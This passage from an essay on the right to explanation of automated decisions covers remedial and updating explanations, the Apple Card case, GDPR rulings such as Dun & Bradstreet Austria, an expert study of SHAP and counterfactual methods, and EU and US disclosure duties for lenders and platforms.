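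They derive two rights from this argument. People harmed or wronged by an automated system have a right to a "remedial explanation" of what happened and why. People who have not been harmed have a right to an "updating explanation". For example, a student who has used a job-search engine for a year can ask how it has processed her data since she accepted its terms.

Kim and Routledge's main example of a remedial explanation is the Apple Card. In 2019 David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, said it did not make decisions based on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge think that Jamie Hansson should have received an intelligible account of why the system produced her result, including the specific features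 it used. A public justification of the card's aims would not have explained her result, and a list of the main factors beforehand would probably not have prepared her for it.

Explanations afterwards can also support control in advance, because a person can use an updating explanation to check whether what she learned at the start is still true. But the argument from trust is vulnerable to Bordt and colleagues' criticism. A company that chooses its explanations to protect itself may seem trustworthy when it isn't, and its willingness to explain is good evidence of trustworthiness only if someone can check what it says.

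Another difficulty with the right to a remedial explanation is that a person may need an explanation to discover that a system has wronged her. Jamie Hansson could compare her credit limit with that of her husband, who had similar finances and a much higher limit. An applicant with nobody to compare herself to might accept a low limit without suspecting a problem, so she would have to rely on updating explanations or on someone who examines many people's results.

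## What the law requires people to be told beforehand

Some laws in the European Union and the United States require lenders to notify people before a decision, and others require them to give reasons afterward.

### Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

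Three other articles require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, as well as their significance and likely consequences. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person herself, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks what it is doing with the data. A loan applicant should therefore receive the Article 13 notice when she hands over her details, before the lender decides. When the lender buys data about her from someone else, it can have up to a month to tell her, and it may have refused her the loan by then.

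The duty does little for people who plan further ahead. A student five years away from her first loan has given the lender no data, so the lender does not have to tell her anything yet. She can only read the notice it publishes for current applicants, which may change before she applies.

The duty also clearly applies only when the machine decides alone, which would let many lenders escape it by having an employee sign the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that an automated credit score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract, so the agency must give the explanation. This can help people in advance, because an agency often has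 a file on someone long before she applies for a loan. She can ask about it under Article 15 at reasonable intervals, although the agency might object that no lender has relied on her score yet.

### Two readings of the same phrase

Scholars disagreed for years about whether "logic involved" covers only the system in general or also individual decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued for the narrower reading. Notices under Articles 13 and 14 normally come before a decision, so they argued that these can describe only how a system works. Article 15 uses the same words and also refers to "envisaged" consequences, which points to the future, so they concluded that it requires nothing more, even when someone asks after a refusal. Recital 71 does mention a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals explain a regulation's purpose and are not binding by themselves.

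On this reading, the GDPR requires a global, ex ante explanation, but not much detail. A lender could comply by describing the types of data it uses and what its scores are for.

Selbst and Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as exercise her right to contest the decision. Someone who asks under Article 15 after being refused a loan needs to know what happened in her case. Article 15 uses the same wording as the provisions on advance notice, but this does not prevent the lender from telling her, because it has more information by then. While scholars still disagreed, France and Hungary wrote a right to an explanation into their own laws.

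### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court addressed the question in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The score it disclosed indicated very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

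An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

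The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. With the formula and all the intervals, CK could have worked out her own score and anyone else's. Nothing else in the European or American rules comes as close to a demand for a complete global explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. It did not adopt the list. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because people cannot understand it. But complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining.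 People must at least be able to tell which of their data the system used.

The Court suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court left the final judgement to the Austrian court, so such a statement may not always be enough.

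The ruling rejects the narrow reading in the scholars' dispute, at least for requests made after a decision. Its effect on notices given beforehand is less certain. The Court treated Article 15 as forming a whole with Articles 13 and 14, so the standard of "procedure and principles" presumably applies to them too. But nobody can explain a result that does not exist yet, and the Court said the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise describes an explanation that lets someone understand and challenge a decision. A person who wants to know what to change before she applies therefore has to rely on a rule designed mainly for people who have already been refused.

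The Court's objection to formulas also depends on whether people can follow them. The lender with the five-item scorecard could publish its points and its threshold of 65, and any applicant could use them. The Court did not say that an explanation must be incomplete, and nothing in the judgment suggests that the lender would be wrong to publish this concise, intelligible rule.

CK's contradictory score also raised the problem of how anyone can tell whether an explanation is true. The Court held that if the actual assessment differed from what the agency had told her, the agency must explain how it arrived at the actual one, but the ruling did not give her a right to test the model herself.

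### What legal experts thought of current methods

Software already produces explanations of the kind the Court had in mind, and *The explanation dialogues* tested whether people who know the GDPR find them adequate. The researchers approached about thirty legal experts, received nine completed questionnaires, and held six interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts imagined that they were advising a bank. The bank used a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, trained on German credit data, and it refused anyone whose predicted risk reached 0.5. The forest was right about 81.5% of the time. Every expert saw a global SHAP plot and two of three local explanations:

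| Explanation | What it gives the customer | Experts who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | The average importance of each feature | 9 |
| Local SHAP | Each feature's contribution to her result | 8 |
| DiCE | Two similar files that would have succeeded | 6 |
| LORE | A rule that led to her result and one that would have reversed it | 4 |

Each expert judged the explanations twice, once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high risk and once for a customer it had classed wrongly. Their answers differed little between the two cases, and most wanted the same information whether or not the decision favoured the customer.

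The global plot did worst. Experts complained that it showed nothing about the individual customer, neither her own values nor how much each had counted in her result. They also thought an average customer would not understand it. One expert tried to use it to argue that a customer was creditworthy but could not build a coherent case.

The local explanations did better but still left gaps. A small majority of the experts thought the DiCE examples would help a customer contest a refusal, partly because she could check whether the bank had entered her data correctly. But most did not think DiCE would let her verify that the decision was lawful and fair. One expert thought it was good for keeping customers happy, since it showed them how to improve their chances, but could hardly imagine using it to detect discrimination. Opinions on local SHAP and LORE were divided.

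The researchers recommend combining global and local explanations with a plain text giving the reasons for the decision. Support for this was modest. In the questionnaire, experts generally preferred local explanations to global ones, though some proposed using both. Only two interviewees raised the combination, and one of them wanted the global explanation first.

The study had nine participants, so it can show what legal experts may object to, but not how common each objection is. It also used only one kind of global explanation. The experts never saw a readable scorecard or a list of whether each feature raises or lowers the result, so their verdict on the plot does not apply to every global explanation. They were judging explanations of decisions already made, so they had no reason to ask which explanations would help someone prepare.

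### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers some decisions that the GDPR may not, because it also applies to systems that only assist a human decision-maker. It focuses on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists uses that generally count as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring. Under the Act, an organisation that uses such a system is its "deployer".

Article 26 requires the notice closest to an advance explanation. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must inform people when they use AI to help make decisions about them. Recital 93, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the notice should include the system's intended purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the person's right to an explanation. A loan applicant would learn that the lender uses a model to assess credit risk, but not necessarily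 that the model considers her debts.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions already taken. As quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, it entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of an Annex III system, have legal or similarly significant effects and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so someone refused by a machine without human involvement would normally rely on the GDPR.

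In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including the notice under Article 26, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 probably helps almost nobody yet. The amended Act covers operators of high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 date only if those systems undergo significant design changes from then on. Taken literally, this means that a lender whose credit model is running today doesn't have to give explanations under Article 86 now, and may never have to if it makes no significant design changes. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their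 design stays the same.

The exemption gives a lender a reason to keep an old model. That could help applicants plan, since an explanation stays true for longer when the model doesn't change, but the exemption also lets the lender avoid giving one. If ordinary retraining does not count as a significant change in design, a lender could replace the weights every month and still treat the model as an old one.

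### Recommenders and their settings

The EU's Digital Services Act covers recommender systems, which choose and rank what people see online. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. The terms must identify the most significant criteria and explain why some matter more than others, in language that users can understand. This explanation is global, because it describes the system as a whole, and ex ante, because anyone can read it before opening an account, but nobody could use it to predict which video they will be shown next.

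The same article requires platforms to disclose any options users have for changing those parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them at any time, with a control that is easy to reach from the feed. Of these laws, this one comes closest to protecting algorithmic control directly, since it pairs a description of the system with a means of influencing it.

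It does not generally require platforms to create such options. The exception is Article 38, which requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. A user who wants fewer gambling videos may not want to give up personalisation altogether, so the quality of the other controls matters more to her. It is debatable whether a button like TikTok's "Not Interested", which users have to look for in a menu, counts as an option for changing a main parameter and so has to be easy to reach.

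### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

American federal law requires lenders to give credit applicants reasons after a refusal, rather than an explanation beforehand. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let a lender say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

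Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence," for example, without adding that the residence was too short. But it must disclose every principal reason, even one that seems odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the lender has to say so even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

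In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, took the view in guidance that lenders may not use a complex model if they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. In further guidance in 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from a sample form. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

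The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Lenders lost an official interpretation, but the statute and the regulation still require specific reasons, and neither makes an exception for complex models. A lender that told applicants only that "the algorithm" had refused them would still break the law. It is now less certain how strictly the bureau would judge reasons that a lender obtains from an approximate method such as SHAP.

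### Notice before use in California and Colorado

California comes much closer to requiring an explanation of the basics of how a system works. Its privacy regulations cover automated technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education, health care and lending. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

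They must then give people a "pre-use notice" before or when they collect the data. The notice must state the specific purpose of the technology and how it processes personal information to reach a decision, including the categories of information that affect its output. It must also describe the kind of output the technology produces, how the business uses it, and how the business would decide about someone who opts out. After a decision, people can ask how the technology worked in their case.

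A job applicant who reads the notice should know what the system is for and what it looks at. The regulations do not expressly require the employer to tell her whether a long gap in her CV helps or hurts. Many loan applicants will get no notice, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law.

Colorado's SB 26-189, which also regulates automated decision-making, is due to start on 1 January 2027 as well.

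### Secrets and gaming

Trade secrecy is the more established of the two main legal grounds companies have for saying less. The GDPR recognises it, but under recital 63 protecting secrets must not lead a company to withhold all information. In CK's case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that a country cannot fix the outcome in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

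The procedure partly addresses the worry that a company will choose whichever explanation suits it, since an authority can compare what the company told the person with how the system works. It is much less useful to someone planning ahead. CK's dispute had lasted more than five years when the Court ruled, and few applicants would go to court over a notice before being refused.

Disclosing a model's basic functionality also reveals far less than companies may fear. Suppose the lender with the five-item scorecard discloses all five items and promises that passing an item never hurts an applicant's chances. A competitor who knows only this still can't tell which of 7,581 possible rules the lender uses to decide the 32 types of applicant. Statements about what would have changed individual results reveal more, and a competitor who collected enough of them could rebuild the rule. For a company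 concerned about secrecy, a general notice of whether passing each item helps or hurts is the safer disclosure.

Some laws also let companies withhold information that would help people game their systems. The EU's 2019 regulation on how platforms and search engines rank businesses required companies to disclose the main ranking parameters, but not anything that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. California's pre-use notice may omit trade secrets and information that would weaken a company's defences against security breaches, deception or fraud.

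Both exceptions concern dishonest or harmful manipulation, a narrower category than what computer scientists call gaming. The applicant who pays off her credit card before the lender checks it, then runs the balance up again, has gamed the model, but it would be hard to call this fraud because the balance she reported was true. A lender that wanted to hide the role of card balances to prevent such gaming would have a stronger case under trade secrecy, though in Europe it would have to persuade an authority or a court.

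### Which demands a lender can meet

None of these laws requires an organisation to let people forecast all its decisions. The European standard does require a concise explanation of the principles actually applied, however complex the model is. Some models may have no description that is both short and accurate, so it may be impossible to meet the standard for them. For the German credit network, three yes/no tests could achieve at most 88% fidelity. If a lender with 100,000 applicants a year published a table with that fidelity, the table would misdescribe 12,000 decisions a year. The GDPR sets no minimum fidelity, so the lender could not tell whether a court would accept the table as a fair simplification or reject it as false.

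The American duty to give principal reasons raises a similar difficulty. A scorecard shows how many points the applicant lost on each item, but different methods of explaining a neural network's decision can produce different reasons. Under the withdrawn guidance, lenders would have had to give up a model when this happened. Without that guidance, they are more likely to choose one method and defend it.

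Statements about what a change would do are easier to get right, because the lender can check them on the model. The Court's suggestion in CK's case therefore points to a duty that a lender can meet even if its model is complex. The law accepts partial understanding, but the parts it requires people to be told are often not the ones that give them control.

| Duty | When people are told | What they learn about the inputs | Whether they learn which way an input pushes |
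|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | On collection, or usually within a month if the data come from elsewhere | The logic involved | Not expressly required |
| GDPR, Article 15 | On request | Which of their data the system used, and how | A statement of what would have changed the result may suffice |
| AI Act, Article 26 | No set time; from December 2027 | Nothing specific | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | After the decision | The main elements of the decision | Not expressly required |
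| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | At any time, in the terms | The most significant criteria | Not expressly required, but any options for changing them are |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | After a refusal | The principal reasons | No |
| California's pre-use notice | By the time of collection | The categories that affect the output | Not expressly required |

The last column shows the main weakness of these duties. Several could produce only a bare list of inputs, which Selbst and Powles compared to a placebo. An applicant can often guess whether an input helps or hurts her, as with missed payments. She is more likely to guess wrong about the age of an old account or the number of credit cards she holds, and a notice that named only the inputs would not help her prepare for those.

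European lenders could close much of this gap in the notice that Article 13 of the GDPR already requires. The lender with the scorecard could tell every applicant that reducing debt to below 40% of income raises the score, but that closing an old account to do so may cancel part of the gain. It could test both statements on copies of past files before printing them. No court has yet held that the GDPR requires lenders to do this.
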